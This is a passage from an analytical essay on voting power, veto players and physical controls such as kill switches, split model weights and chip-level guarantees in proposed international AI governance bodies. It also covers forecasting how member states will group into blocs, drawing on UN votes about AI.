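Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could become very disproportionate later, even if they matched populations at the start. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and rosehadshar, 2026), the forum version of the essay, gives the difficulty of designing such a government as another reason to make the first arrangements temporary. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI would have members agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But amending the treaty is a major decision, which cannot pass without the US. If the same rule governed the permanent arrangements, the US could block any that reduced its share.

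Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the forum version, pointed out that rapid population growth could also let a single faction take over a democracy from within. Fixing each country's votes would not prevent this, because the faction would control those votes once it controlled the government.

Intelsat for AGI would set vote shares only partly in advance. The US would keep 52% of the equity, but its share of the votes would fall from 77.6% to 57.8% if states bought all the shares on sale. A forecaster would have to recalculate after each sale.

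### Why the indices disagree

When the US needs any five partners, it has 6.4 times as much power as another founder by the Shapley–Shubik index but only 2.7 times as much by the Banzhaf index. The two indices differ far more for the UN Security Council, where a permanent member has about 100 times the power of a temporary member by Shapley–Shubik and 10 times by Banzhaf, according to *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe 2026). The ratio is only 2.5 by the less common Deegan–Packel index.

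All three figures come from the rule that a proposal needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten temporary ones. The calculation treats a permanent member's abstention as a no vote, which is stricter than the Council's practice. A temporary member is pivotal only when it comes ninth in the order, after all five permanent members and exactly three temporary ones. Few random orders put all five permanent members in the first eight places, so a temporary member's Shapley–Shubik index is 0.19%, compared with 19.6% for a permanent member.

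The Banzhaf index gives every combination of members equal weight. A permanent member has 848 swings and a temporary one has 84. The Deegan–Packel index counts only minimal winning coalitions and divides the credit for each equally among its members. Here every such coalition has nine members, including all the permanent ones. Each temporary member is in 40% of these coalitions, so a permanent member's score is 2.5 times a temporary member's.

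| Comparison | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | Deegan–Packel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent and temporary members of the Security Council | About 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| The US and another founder of Intelsat for AGI | 6.4 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

Abe warns that critics of a voting rule can choose an index that makes power look concentrated, while its defenders can choose one that makes power look dispersed. Abe proposes a single measure of concentration for the whole body, based on the sum of the squared Deegan–Packel indices. On a scale where a body controlled by one member scores 1, Intelsat for AGI would score 0.115 if the US needed any five partners and 0.111 if all nine founders had to agree. These scores are too close to help much in choosing between the rules, even though only the US has a veto under the first and every founder has one under the second.

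Felsenthal and Machover suggest choosing an index according to what is at stake. The Shapley–Shubik index estimates how much of a prize each member can expect when the winners divide it among themselves. The Banzhaf index measures a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. If Intelsat for AGI released a model's weights, the release would affect every member, however it had voted. Members would also receive profits according to their equity rather than their votes. The Banzhaf index therefore seems more suitable for most of the organization's major decisions. Shapley–Shubik might suit a vote on which company should build AGI, if the governments on the winning side could divide the work among themselves.

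There is little evidence on which index is more realistic. Felsenthal and Machover cite Dennis Leech's study of large companies with a few very large shareholders and many small ones. In that study, the Banzhaf index matched expert judgements of the large shareholders' power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did. Intelsat for AGI would also have a dominant shareholder, but far fewer small ones.

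### What the members want

Both indices count coalitions whose members might never vote together. In *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1996) argue that this makes the indices useless for studying EU decisions. Their example is a council of seven governments, each with one vote, in which a decision needs five votes. The governments are numbered from 1 to 7 by how much European integration they want. They can form 21 groups of five, and a conventional index gives each government one-seventh of the power.

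One of the 21 groups consists of governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If all of them preferred a proposal to the existing policy, government 5 would too, because its position lies between those of 4 and 6. It would also vote yes, giving the group more members than it needs to win. Garrett and Tsebelis conclude that only three groups of five can form: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Governments 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three, while 1 and 7 belong to one each. If a government's power is measured by how many of these groups it belongs to, 3, 4 and 5 each have three times as much power as 1 or 7.

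Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, found a flaw in this reasoning. Garrett and Tsebelis require the governments that vote yes to be neighbours, but not those that vote no. If each government votes for the proposal or the existing policy, whichever is closer to its own position, the no voters must be neighbours too. Governments 2 to 6 could not win against 1 and 7, which are at opposite ends. That leaves two groups, 1 to 5 and 3 to 7. The three governments in the middle belong to both and the other four to one each, so the advantage of the middle falls from 3:1 to 2:1. The correction weakens the example, but governments with equal votes still have unequal influence.

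Their main reply is that an index should leave preferences out because it is meant to measure only the voting rule, treated as "an empty shell". Governments and their policies change, while a charter may last for decades, so its drafters should not fit the votes to the governments of the day. An index also provides a baseline. If two members have equal indices but unequal influence, the difference must come from their preferences, alliances or diplomacy. For votes many years away, on issues nobody can foresee, Felsenthal and Machover think the best available estimate is to treat all combinations of votes as equally likely.

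They agree, however, that an index does not validly measure the power that known members have over a known issue. Garrett and Tsebelis are therefore right that forecasting a particular vote requires knowing the members' preferences. Suppose the founders of Intelsat for AGI differed over how much testing a model needs before deployment, and the US wanted the least. To deploy early, the US would need the support of the five founders whose views were closest to its own. It would probably have to compromise with the fifth, which would be the hardest of them to persuade. The US could ignore the three most cautious founders, although their indices would be the same as the fifth's.

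Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, also object that indices cannot capture the procedures that decide who sets the agenda. A member whose proposals are hard to amend can shape the result before anyone votes. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the mathematics can combine the rules of several bodies into one. That would help with a proposal that passes through a commission, a council and a parliament, but it doesn't show which proposal a member would make. Forethought does not specify who could put proposals to the board of Intelsat for AGI. Deciding who can do so is not on the list of major decisions, so the US could presumably settle it alone. The US could then propose the version it liked best among those that five other founders would accept.

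Some researchers have tried to put preferences into the index itself. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (Napel and Widgrén, 2005) defends the idea against critics who consider it impossible. Felsenthal and Machover favour a method by Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt, which represents each member's preferred policy as a point in space. The method compares the average distance between that point and the outcomes with the average distance for an onlooker who has no vote. The smaller a member's distance is relative to the onlooker's, the more power the member has. If nothing is known about the members' preferences, the results are proportional to the Penrose measure. Felsenthal and Machover caution that researchers can rarely measure governments' preferences accurately enough to get reliable figures.

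## Finding the vetoes, written and unwritten

Forecasters can rarely measure governments' preferences accurately, but they can find the veto players without doing so. A member has a veto if its refusal would stop the others from passing a decision or carrying it out.

A member can have a veto because a clause grants it outright, or because the voting threshold is so high that the member's votes alone can defeat any proposal. A member may also be able to block a decision because it controls something physical needed to carry it out, such as a data centre, and counting votes will not reveal this kind of veto.

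### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, has drafted the full text of an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a halt to frontier AI development (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025.

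Article III creates an Executive Council and a technical body headed by a Director-General. The Council would start with two members, the US and China, though other countries could join the agreement without a seat. It would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the Director-General and approve inspections of suspicious sites. Every new decision would need both members, so the pair would be the only winning coalition and either could block alone. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions.

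These vetoes reach further than they may first seem. The Council can recall the Director-General, but if recall requires both members' agreement, one government could keep an official the other distrusted in office until the four-year term ended. Under Article III alone, either member could refuse to approve an inspection of its own sites. The technical body could order a pause in a training run that showed worrying signs, but the state hosting the run could apparently veto the order. The draft partly makes up for this by having each state check on the other with its own intelligence services.

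The Director-General would have one power that neither member could block in advance. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both members approved it. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue the same change every month. It is also unclear whether a member could veto the change during the 30 days, because one clause gives each member a veto over the technical body and another keeps emergency changes in force for the whole period.

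### Who gains when nothing passes

If the two members disagree about changing the limit on training runs, the existing limit stays. This favours the member that wants less restriction, because a fixed limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models that would have needed nine times as much computation when the limit was set. After five years, it would allow models that would have needed 243 times as much.

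To keep the limit equally strict, the Council would have to cut it to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. A member that preferred looser limits could refuse each cut without having to propose anything.

The draft also bans research into better algorithms, which would slow the loosening of the limit if the ban worked, but progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on its own reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. If researchers made a similar discovery while the Council was deadlocked, an emergency cut would help for only 30 days.

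Individual training runs have the opposite default. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could not start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing, so a deadlock would block the run. Whether the two governments gained or lost from a deadlock would therefore depend on what they were deciding.

| Decision | If the US and China disagree | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
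| Lower the limit on training runs | The old limit stays | The member that wants less restriction |
| Keep an emergency restriction after 30 days | The restriction lapses | The member that wants less restriction |
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The run cannot start | The member that wants more restriction |
| Exempt a medical or other project from the limit | The project stays under the limit | The member that wants more restriction |
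| Approve a new training technique | Runs above 10²² FLOP cannot use it | The member that wants more restriction |

Drafters could reverse the advantage without changing the vetoes. If the limit fell by two-thirds each year unless both members agreed to hold it, a refusal would favour the member that wanted a stricter limit. If algorithms then improved more slowly than expected, the limit would become too strict, and the member that wanted a looser one would have to bargain for it.

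### The case for two seats, and the case against

Scher and colleagues want a small Council because the agreement can adapt faster if fewer states have to approve a change. They also argue that no agreement could work without both the US and China. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They expect the two countries together to bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, by imposing sanctions.

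Excluded states have good reasons to object. A French laboratory that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, while France would have no say over similar runs in either country. Every member would have 120 days to move its chip clusters into declared sites if they were more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States without a seat could join the Council's debates if invited, and see sensitive information for that purpose, but could not vote. The Council's members would pay the whole regular budget, which would partly compensate the excluded states.

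A state that stayed out would lose access to AI chips, so it might join despite these objections. But Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other strong states would join only if the agreement suited their security and economic interests. They leave the final membership of the agreement's own Council to negotiation. Taiwan's position is especially awkward because it makes most of the world's AI chips but would have no seat. Under the draft, it would accept the rules by declaration, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

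### What each added veto costs

Giving seats to Britain, France and Russia, the other permanent members of the Security Council, would answer part of the objection but raise the number of vetoes from two to five. Suppose each member favours a given change with probability 0.7, independently of the others. With n members, the change passes with probability 0.7ⁿ, which is 49% for two members, 34% for three and 17% for five. For five members to have an even chance of agreeing, each would have to favour the change with probability about 0.87.

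The problem is worse for a limit that needs frequent updating. With two members, the chance of passing a cut three years in a row is 0.49³, or 12%, although one large cut could make up for earlier failures.

Independence is a strong assumption because governments see much of the same evidence. A serious accident might persuade all of them at once. Suppose the evidence for a change is strong half the time and weak the other half, and each member favours the change with probability 0.95 when the evidence is strong and 0.45 when it is weak. Each member still favours 70% of changes on average, but five members now agree far more often.

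| Members with a veto | Independent views | Views that follow shared evidence | Identical views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 55% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 47% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 40% | 70% |

Rivalry has the opposite effect. If a restriction that hurts one member usually helps another, the two will tend to favour different changes. Two members that each favour 70% of changes might agree on as few as 40%. Three might agree on only 10%, and five on none.

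The number of vetoes may therefore matter less than who holds them. If Britain's position always lay between those of the US and China, Britain would accept whatever they both accepted, so its veto would block no additional proposals. A new member with more extreme views than either could block many. Sponsors also revise proposals to win over reluctant members, so the percentages are better for comparing councils than for predicting how many changes would pass.

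### A threshold that one member can defeat

The United States can block any IMF decision that requires 85% of the votes on the Board of Governors, the IMF's highest body. It holds 16.49% of those votes, so the other 190 members together have only 83.51%. In general, a member can block a decision alone if the threshold is higher than 100% minus its own share. No clause in the IMF's charter names the United States as having this veto.

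According to the IMF, the 85% threshold applies to decisions such as expelling a member and creating new reserve assets for members. It also applies to amending the charter, which requires the support of three-fifths of the members as well. The US can therefore block any amendment that would lower the threshold and remove its veto, but it needs allies to block decisions that require 50% or 70%. France, Germany, Italy and the UK have 16.39% of the votes between them, so they could also defeat an 85% decision if all four withheld their support.

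A power index can fail to show this veto at all. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) calculated the Banzhaf index of every IMF member for decision thresholds from 50% to 87%.

| Member | Banzhaf index at 50% | Banzhaf index at 85% | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 2.91% | 16.49% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 2.91% | 6.14% |
| China | 5.49% | 2.91% | 6.08% |
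| Germany | 4.84% | 2.91% | 5.31% |

At an 85% threshold, the four countries have the same index to two decimal places, but only the US can block alone. Few combinations of members reach 85%, and most of those that do only just reach it, so they would fail if any one of their largest members left. Germany therefore has almost as many swings as the US. The index does not show that the other members could still pass a proposal without Germany if nearly all of them supported it.

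Petróczy also found that members' power would best match their votes at a threshold of 58% or 60%, depending on the measure of mismatch. At 58%, the US would have no veto, and its power index would be 16.94%, close to its share of the votes. About 26% of all combinations of members could pass a proposal, compared with roughly half under a simple majority. A closer match between power and votes might not produce better decisions, and the US would have to agree to the change.

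The US veto has delayed a major IMF reform. In 2010, IMF members agreed to change how they chose the Executive Board and to increase their quotas, the financial commitments that largely determine their votes. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reported that by April 2015 most members had approved the reform, but the US had not. US law required Congress to authorise the change, so in practice a legislature with no vote at the IMF held the veto. *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, by Ranck and Smith, attributes much of the delay to a five-year struggle between Congress and the executive branch. By 21 January 2016, members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*.

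A forecaster should therefore find out who must consent within each veto state. A president who supports an AI agreement might still be unable to secure the country's approval if the agreement needs new laws or money.

Another quota increase has been awaiting members' consent since December 2023. It would raise quotas by 50% and leave the balance of votes unchanged. It needs written consent from members that hold 85% of the quotas (IMF, 2025). The Trump administration asked Congress to approve it in the budget request for 2026. In May, the IMF gave members another six months to consent (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026), which moved the deadline to 15 November (Yaregal, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, 2026). Until enough members consent, the old quotas remain in force.

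A member can also lose some of its voting share without losing its veto. The US has reduced its share at the IMF and World Bank to make room for new members, but has protected its veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Its IMF share is about 1.5 percentage points above what it needs to keep that veto. If the IMF created 10% more votes and gave them all to other members, the US share would fall to 14.99% and the others could reach the 85% threshold without it. China holds 26.4% of the votes at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, whose creation it led, so it can block any decision there that needs three-quarters of the votes.

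An AI body that sold shares could remove a veto in the same way, without amending its charter. Any member whose veto depended on a threshold would need to watch every sale.

### Who holds the switches and the weights

In Intelsat for AGI, the US could block any vote. Forethought proposes two physical controls in case the US ignored the other founders, for example by seizing the data centres once AGI existed. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

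Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If one could, New Zealand would have a veto over running any model, however few votes it had, and the project would need every founder's consent to keep operating. If each of the nine founders independently had a 5% chance of using its switch in a given year, the chance that none did would be only 63% (0.95⁹). If six founders had to act together, no single founder could stop the project, but the US could not prevent the other eight from stopping it.

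The coalitions that could decrypt the divided weights differ from those that could vote to release them. If only the founders vote, releasing a model's weights requires the US and at least five others, and 93 groups of founders meet that condition. Any six founders could decrypt the weights, and 130 groups have at least six members. The extra 37 groups all exclude the US, and they could decrypt a model they had no authority to release.

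Dividing the weights would make no difference to a release that followed the rules, because any group that could win the vote could also decrypt them. It would matter if some founders broke the rules. Any four founders could withhold their parts to stop the US from decrypting stored weights, and six founders could decrypt the weights against US wishes. Those six might also have somewhere to run the model, since half of the project's computing power would be outside the US.

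The location of the computing power could create a veto by itself. With half of the project's chips on US soil, the US could block any training run that needed more than half of the total. If Japan hosted the other half, it could block such a run too. If the eight other founders split that half equally, each would host only 6.25% of the total, and withdrawing one share would slow most runs rather than stop them.

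The treaty text appended to the proposal omits the kill switches and the divided weights. It keeps half of the computing power in the US and puts the other half in one or more founding countries. The US is a founding country, so, read literally, the text means the US could host all of the computing power.

Countries in the chip supply chain also have some control from outside the data centres. Forethought suggests they could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. The Netherlands, home of the leading maker of those machines, could use that threat to obstruct a plan to expand the project over several years, but not to stop a model already running on installed chips.

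### Chips that obey several governments

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", propose building the veto into AI chips. An extra processor in each chip would enforce agreed rules. It might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. The rules would change only when enough governments had approved an update with cryptographic signatures, which the chip could verify.

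In the simplest version, a small group of major states or blocs would all have to sign, so each would have a veto. Aarne and Petrie point out that the most risk-tolerant signatory would then determine how strict the rules could be. A larger group would make abuse harder, but it would probably include a more risk-tolerant government.

If an update instead needs k of n votes, a state needs at least n − k + 1 votes to block it alone. With nine votes and a threshold of six, for example, it needs four. Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, but that would leave the other states with the k votes they need to pass the update.

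Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, other states could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or force a leading country to share its technology. Smaller states might see little reason to join a system run by a few powerful ones, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting them sign as a bloc. The k-of-n rule has an advantage for states that fear a single dominant power, because a large majority could restrain that power.

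Updates would expire, perhaps after three months, so nobody could keep using old rules indefinitely. How much refusing to sign can achieve depends on what happens when an update expires.

| When the current rules expire | What one signatory can do by refusing to sign |
|---|---|
| Chips lock down | Shut down every chip in the system |
| A majority of signatories can extend the old rules | Block new rules, but not shut down the chips |
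| Chips fall back on a basic set of rules | Stop large-scale research, while small computations continue |

If the chips locked down, a government that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie's basic design therefore lets a majority extend the old rules. With only three signatories, two could still pressure the third by both refusing to extend them. Letting any one signatory extend the rules would prevent this, but a government could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.

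Aarne and Petrie also consider the argument for accepting the lockdown. If frontier AI could endanger everyone, there is a case for letting it continue only while every major power consents.

### Would the controls hold against the host?

A host government has physical access to the data centre, and the staff are subject to its laws. If a kill switch works by sending a stop signal, the host can defeat it by cutting the connection. A chip that needs regular permission to keep running is harder to defeat, because cutting the connection eventually stops it. The host would have to alter the hardware or forge the permission.

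A determined state might manage that. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could trust tamper protection without inspections. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock down if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of new chips. Testing one in every 1,000 would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips.

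Scher and colleagues are more sceptical of remote controls. They argue that the technology is immature, and that owners who had hidden their chips could decline to update the software. Their draft relies on gathering the chips at known sites, where inspectors can watch them and other states could disable them if a government broke the agreement.

The divided weights of Intelsat for AGI look weaker than the kill switches in one respect. Encryption protects a stored model, but a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run it. Once six founders had agreed to deploy a model in the US, only hardware security would stop the US from taking a usable copy. Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a model might require breaking into just one device, whereas secretly training a forbidden model would require altering many.

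Even if the US could not obtain the existing weights, it could train a replacement on the half of the computing power located on its soil. The companies that Forethought names as possible contractors are American or American-owned, so the US could also draw on much of the expertise. The other founders' controls might therefore only delay a US takeover, though the delay could still be valuable if it gave them time to respond.

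A forecast should treat these controls differently depending on whether the host is likely to obey the rules. Any four founders of Intelsat for AGI can block a decision to decrypt stored weights. But if the US, as host, were prepared to seize the data centres, those four could count on their veto only until the encryption or hardware failed or the US trained a replacement model.

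## Grouping members into the blocs they will vote in

Any four of the eight non-US founders of Intelsat for AGI could stop the US from decrypting stored weights, which makes 70 possible groups of four. Few of those groups are likely to act together. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the UK already share intelligence, so they seem a more plausible four than New Zealand, Germany, South Korea and the UK. A bloc is a set of members who agree to vote the same way or do so in practice. Once a forecaster has identified the blocs, there are far fewer coalitions to consider.

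The nine founders have only 512 possible combinations of votes, but WAICO's 38 founding members have about 275 billion, too many for anyone to consider them all.

### Coalitions of neighbours

*Conflict of Interest* (1970), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, tried to explain which parties form governments together and suggested a way to shorten the list. Axelrod ordered the parties along a line, such as from left to right, and expected neighbours to form coalitions because they have less to quarrel about. The theory predicts a coalition of adjacent parties that has enough votes, and that would have too few votes or a gap if any member left. Such a coalition can include a party whose votes it doesn't need if that party sits between two others whose votes it does need.

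Garrett and Tsebelis applied the same restriction to their seven EU governments. Suppose an analyst could rank WAICO's 38 founding members by how much they want common technical standards, and only neighbours in this ranking could form a coalition. At a full meeting, where a proposal needs 26 votes to pass, there would be only 13 possible groups of 26, from members 1 to 26 up to members 13 to 38. The 14 members in positions 13 to 26 are in all 13 groups, so a sponsor could not win without all of them. If the opponents must be neighbours too, as Felsenthal and Machover argued, only the first and last of these groups are possible.

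The blocs depend on how members are ranked, and one ranking may not suit every decision. A government that wants strict limits on training runs might also want cheap access to chips, and governments ranked close to it on one question could oppose it on the other.

### Estimating positions from past votes

The simplest evidence is how often two governments have voted the same way, but a change in the subjects put to a vote can distort it. Suppose a body holds ten votes in a year. The US stands alone in eight of them and votes with Canada and its other allies against everyone else in the other two, so Canada agrees with the US 20% of the time. If the next year the US stands alone in two votes and sides with its allies in eight, Canada's agreement with the US rises to 80%, even though neither government's positions have changed.

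Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten addressed this problem in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017). Their model gives each government a position θ for each year. Each resolution has a slope β, which measures how strongly positions affect votes on it, and two cut points, γ₁ and γ₂. A government's resistance to a resolution is

z = βθ + ε

where ε is a random term with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The government votes yes if z is below γ₁, no if it is above γ₂, and abstains if it is in between.

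Suppose β is 1 and the cut points are 0.5 and 1. A government at position 0 would vote yes with probability 69%, abstain with probability 15% and vote no with probability 16%. For a government at position 2, the figures would be 7%, 9% and 84%. Forecasting abstentions is useful for a body like WAICO, where they can decide the result.

Many UN resolutions come back year after year with identical wording. The model keeps the slope and cut points of such a resolution fixed, so a change in a government's vote counts as a change in its position rather than in the subject of the vote.

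The resulting scale mostly reflects how far a government supports the international order led by the United States. It draws on votes about every subject the General Assembly handles, and very few of those votes concern AI. A forecaster could start from a government's position on this scale and adjust it using that government's votes on AI.

### What the UN's votes on AI show

In March 2024 the Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 other members backed the text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). By February 2026 the US was opposing the UN's AI panel. It asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 experts and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial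 Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the US in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members cast no recorded vote.

Ukraine abstained, although its representative supported the panel. The representative objected to an expert Russia had nominated, citing that person's links to Russian state institutions. A model that treats an abstention as a halfway position would wrongly place Ukraine between the US and the panel's supporters.

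Nine months later, members split very differently over a text on the panel and the Dialogue. Russia introduced it in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes all UN members. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Russian reports give 42 abstentions.

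| Position on the Russian text | Governments |
|---|---|
| Co-sponsored it with Russia | Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea, Nicaragua |
| Voted yes | Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico, Qatar and others |
| Voted no | United States, UK, EU members, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Paraguay and others |
| Abstained | Zambia and others |

The co-sponsors and most of the yes votes in the table come from *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (Stepunin, 2026), a report for the Russian parliament's newspaper.

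The number of no votes rose from 2 to 57, but the subject of the vote had also changed, so the increase does not mean that 55 governments had come round to the US view of the panel. In February, the EU's members had welcomed the panel in a joint statement with Australia, Canada, South Korea and others. In November, they were voting on a Russian text that took stock of the panel's and the Dialogue's first year.

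The opponents also gave different reasons. According to EconoTimes, the US thought the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. A text with the same aims but better procedure might therefore win over those three countries while the US still voted no.

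Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave another explanation, reported by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*. He said some states had opposed prioritizing help for developing countries and mentioning the concentration of technology in a few companies and states. The draft resolution also called for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty". Chumakov had an interest in this account, but it points to a division that could matter in a stronger body. Rich countries that disagree with the US about whether the UN should study AI might still side with the US against sharing the technology.

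The votes therefore suggest at least two dividing lines. The US was nearly alone on whether the UN should have an AI panel, but most of its closest allies sided with it on the Russian text, though it is hard to tell how much they disliked the contents and how much they disliked the sponsor.

The November majority would also have been too small under many charters. A UN committee needs only a simple majority of those voting yes or no, and 79 of 136 is 58%. Under WAICO's two-thirds rule, 57 no votes would require 114 yes votes, so either 35 of the 47 abstainers would have had to vote yes or 18 opponents would have had to abstain. Zambia abstained because funding had not been secured for developing countries to take part meaningfully in the next Dialogue, so money for travel and staff might have changed some other abstainers' votes too.

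### Alliances, regions and shared regulation

A new body has no voting record, so a forecaster must group its members by other ties. Military alliances help in a large body, but they hardly help to divide the founders of Intelsat for AGI, because nearly all of them are US allies. The UK, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands are in NATO with the US, while Japan, South Korea and Australia have their own defence treaties with it. New Zealand is the only partial exception, because the US suspended its treaty obligations to it in 1986.

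Shared regulation could be a better guide to how members will vote on testing and deployment. Germany and the Netherlands both apply the EU's AI Act, so either would find it awkward to support a common standard that conflicted with it. They are also used to agreeing on a position beforehand, since one member often speaks for the whole EU at the UN. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also tend to agree on positions beforehand, as their joint statement in November showed.

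Regional groups may matter most in WAICO. Ten of its first 29 signatories are African, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania joined later, so at least 13 of the 38 founding members are African. If all 13 voted no at a full meeting, they would barely have enough votes to block a proposal. If one of them abstained, the other 25 members could pass it. African governments have not always been that united on AI. Burkina Faso co-sponsored the Russian text and Egypt voted for it, but Zambia abstained.

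### Pax Silica and dependence on chips

The need for chips ties some governments to the United States more closely than their UN votes suggest. The US leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. In June 2026, it announced steps to expand the group (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). In November, ten governments signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse: the US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

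Just over a week later, India and Qatar voted for the Russian text, while the US, the UK, Australia and Japan voted against it. A forecaster who treated the signatories as a voting bloc would have been wrong about at least two of the ten. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* presents India's signature as part of the rivalry with China, yet India and China voted the same way in the committee.

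One possible reason is that signing required very little. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Supporting a UN text on development also requires little, so India could do both without giving anything up. But India would have to choose a side in a binding vote on which countries may buy chips.

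Five of the ten signatories are founders of Intelsat for AGI. The table shows the founders' membership and what they did in the two UN votes.

| Founder | Scientific panel, February 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Russian text, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voted no | Signed | Voted no |
| UK | Did not oppose | Signed | Voted no |
| Australia | Welcomed it | Signed | Voted no |
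| Japan | Did not oppose | Signed | Voted no |
| South Korea | Welcomed it | Signed | Not reported |
| Canada | Welcomed it | Did not sign | Voted no |
| New Zealand | Did not oppose | Did not sign | Voted no |
| Germany and the Netherlands | Welcomed it, through the EU | Did not sign | Opposed it, through the EU |

Each column suggests a different bloc. In the February vote, none of the eight other founders voted with the US, and five of them had joined the same statement supporting the panel. In November, at least five of the eight, and probably seven, voted with the US. The declaration splits them four and four.

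### States that avoid choosing a side

India's behaviour fits a pattern that *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes in "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technical capacity to matter and enough freedom to work with both the US and China. Tran's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India, all of which signed the San Francisco Declaration.

Tran identifies three strategies for swing states. A swing state can delay committing and hedge, because choosing early might tie it to technology or rules that later lose out. It can side with one power on some issues and the other on the rest. Or it can mediate between competing sets of rules, for example by running a certification scheme that both sides accept.

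The argument for mediation starts from the difficulty of understanding AI models, since even someone with full access to a model's weights may not be able to tell why it produces a given output. Tran argues that regulators therefore rely more on audits, certificates and disclosure, and that influence passes to whoever runs those procedures. The US and China cannot easily verify each other's abilities or promises, so a state that both trust could gain influence by doing the verification.

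A mediator such as Singapore might shape a proposal long before a vote, and neither its vote count nor a power index would measure this influence. But the role depends on both the US and China wanting a go-between. If they would rather inspect each other directly, as in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, Singapore has less to do. A mediator also risks its reputation for neutrality whenever it votes, so it has a reason to abstain or prefer consensus.

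For a forecast, giving a swing state a probability of voting yes on each issue seems better than placing it permanently in a bloc. Suppose a proposal needs 26 votes in a 38-member WAICO Council, where 24 members support it, 11 oppose it and three are undecided. If each undecided member votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of the others, the proposal has a 50% chance of getting the two more votes it needs. If the three always vote together, the chance is still 50%, but a sponsor needs to persuade only one of them to win all three votes.

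### Four founders voting as one

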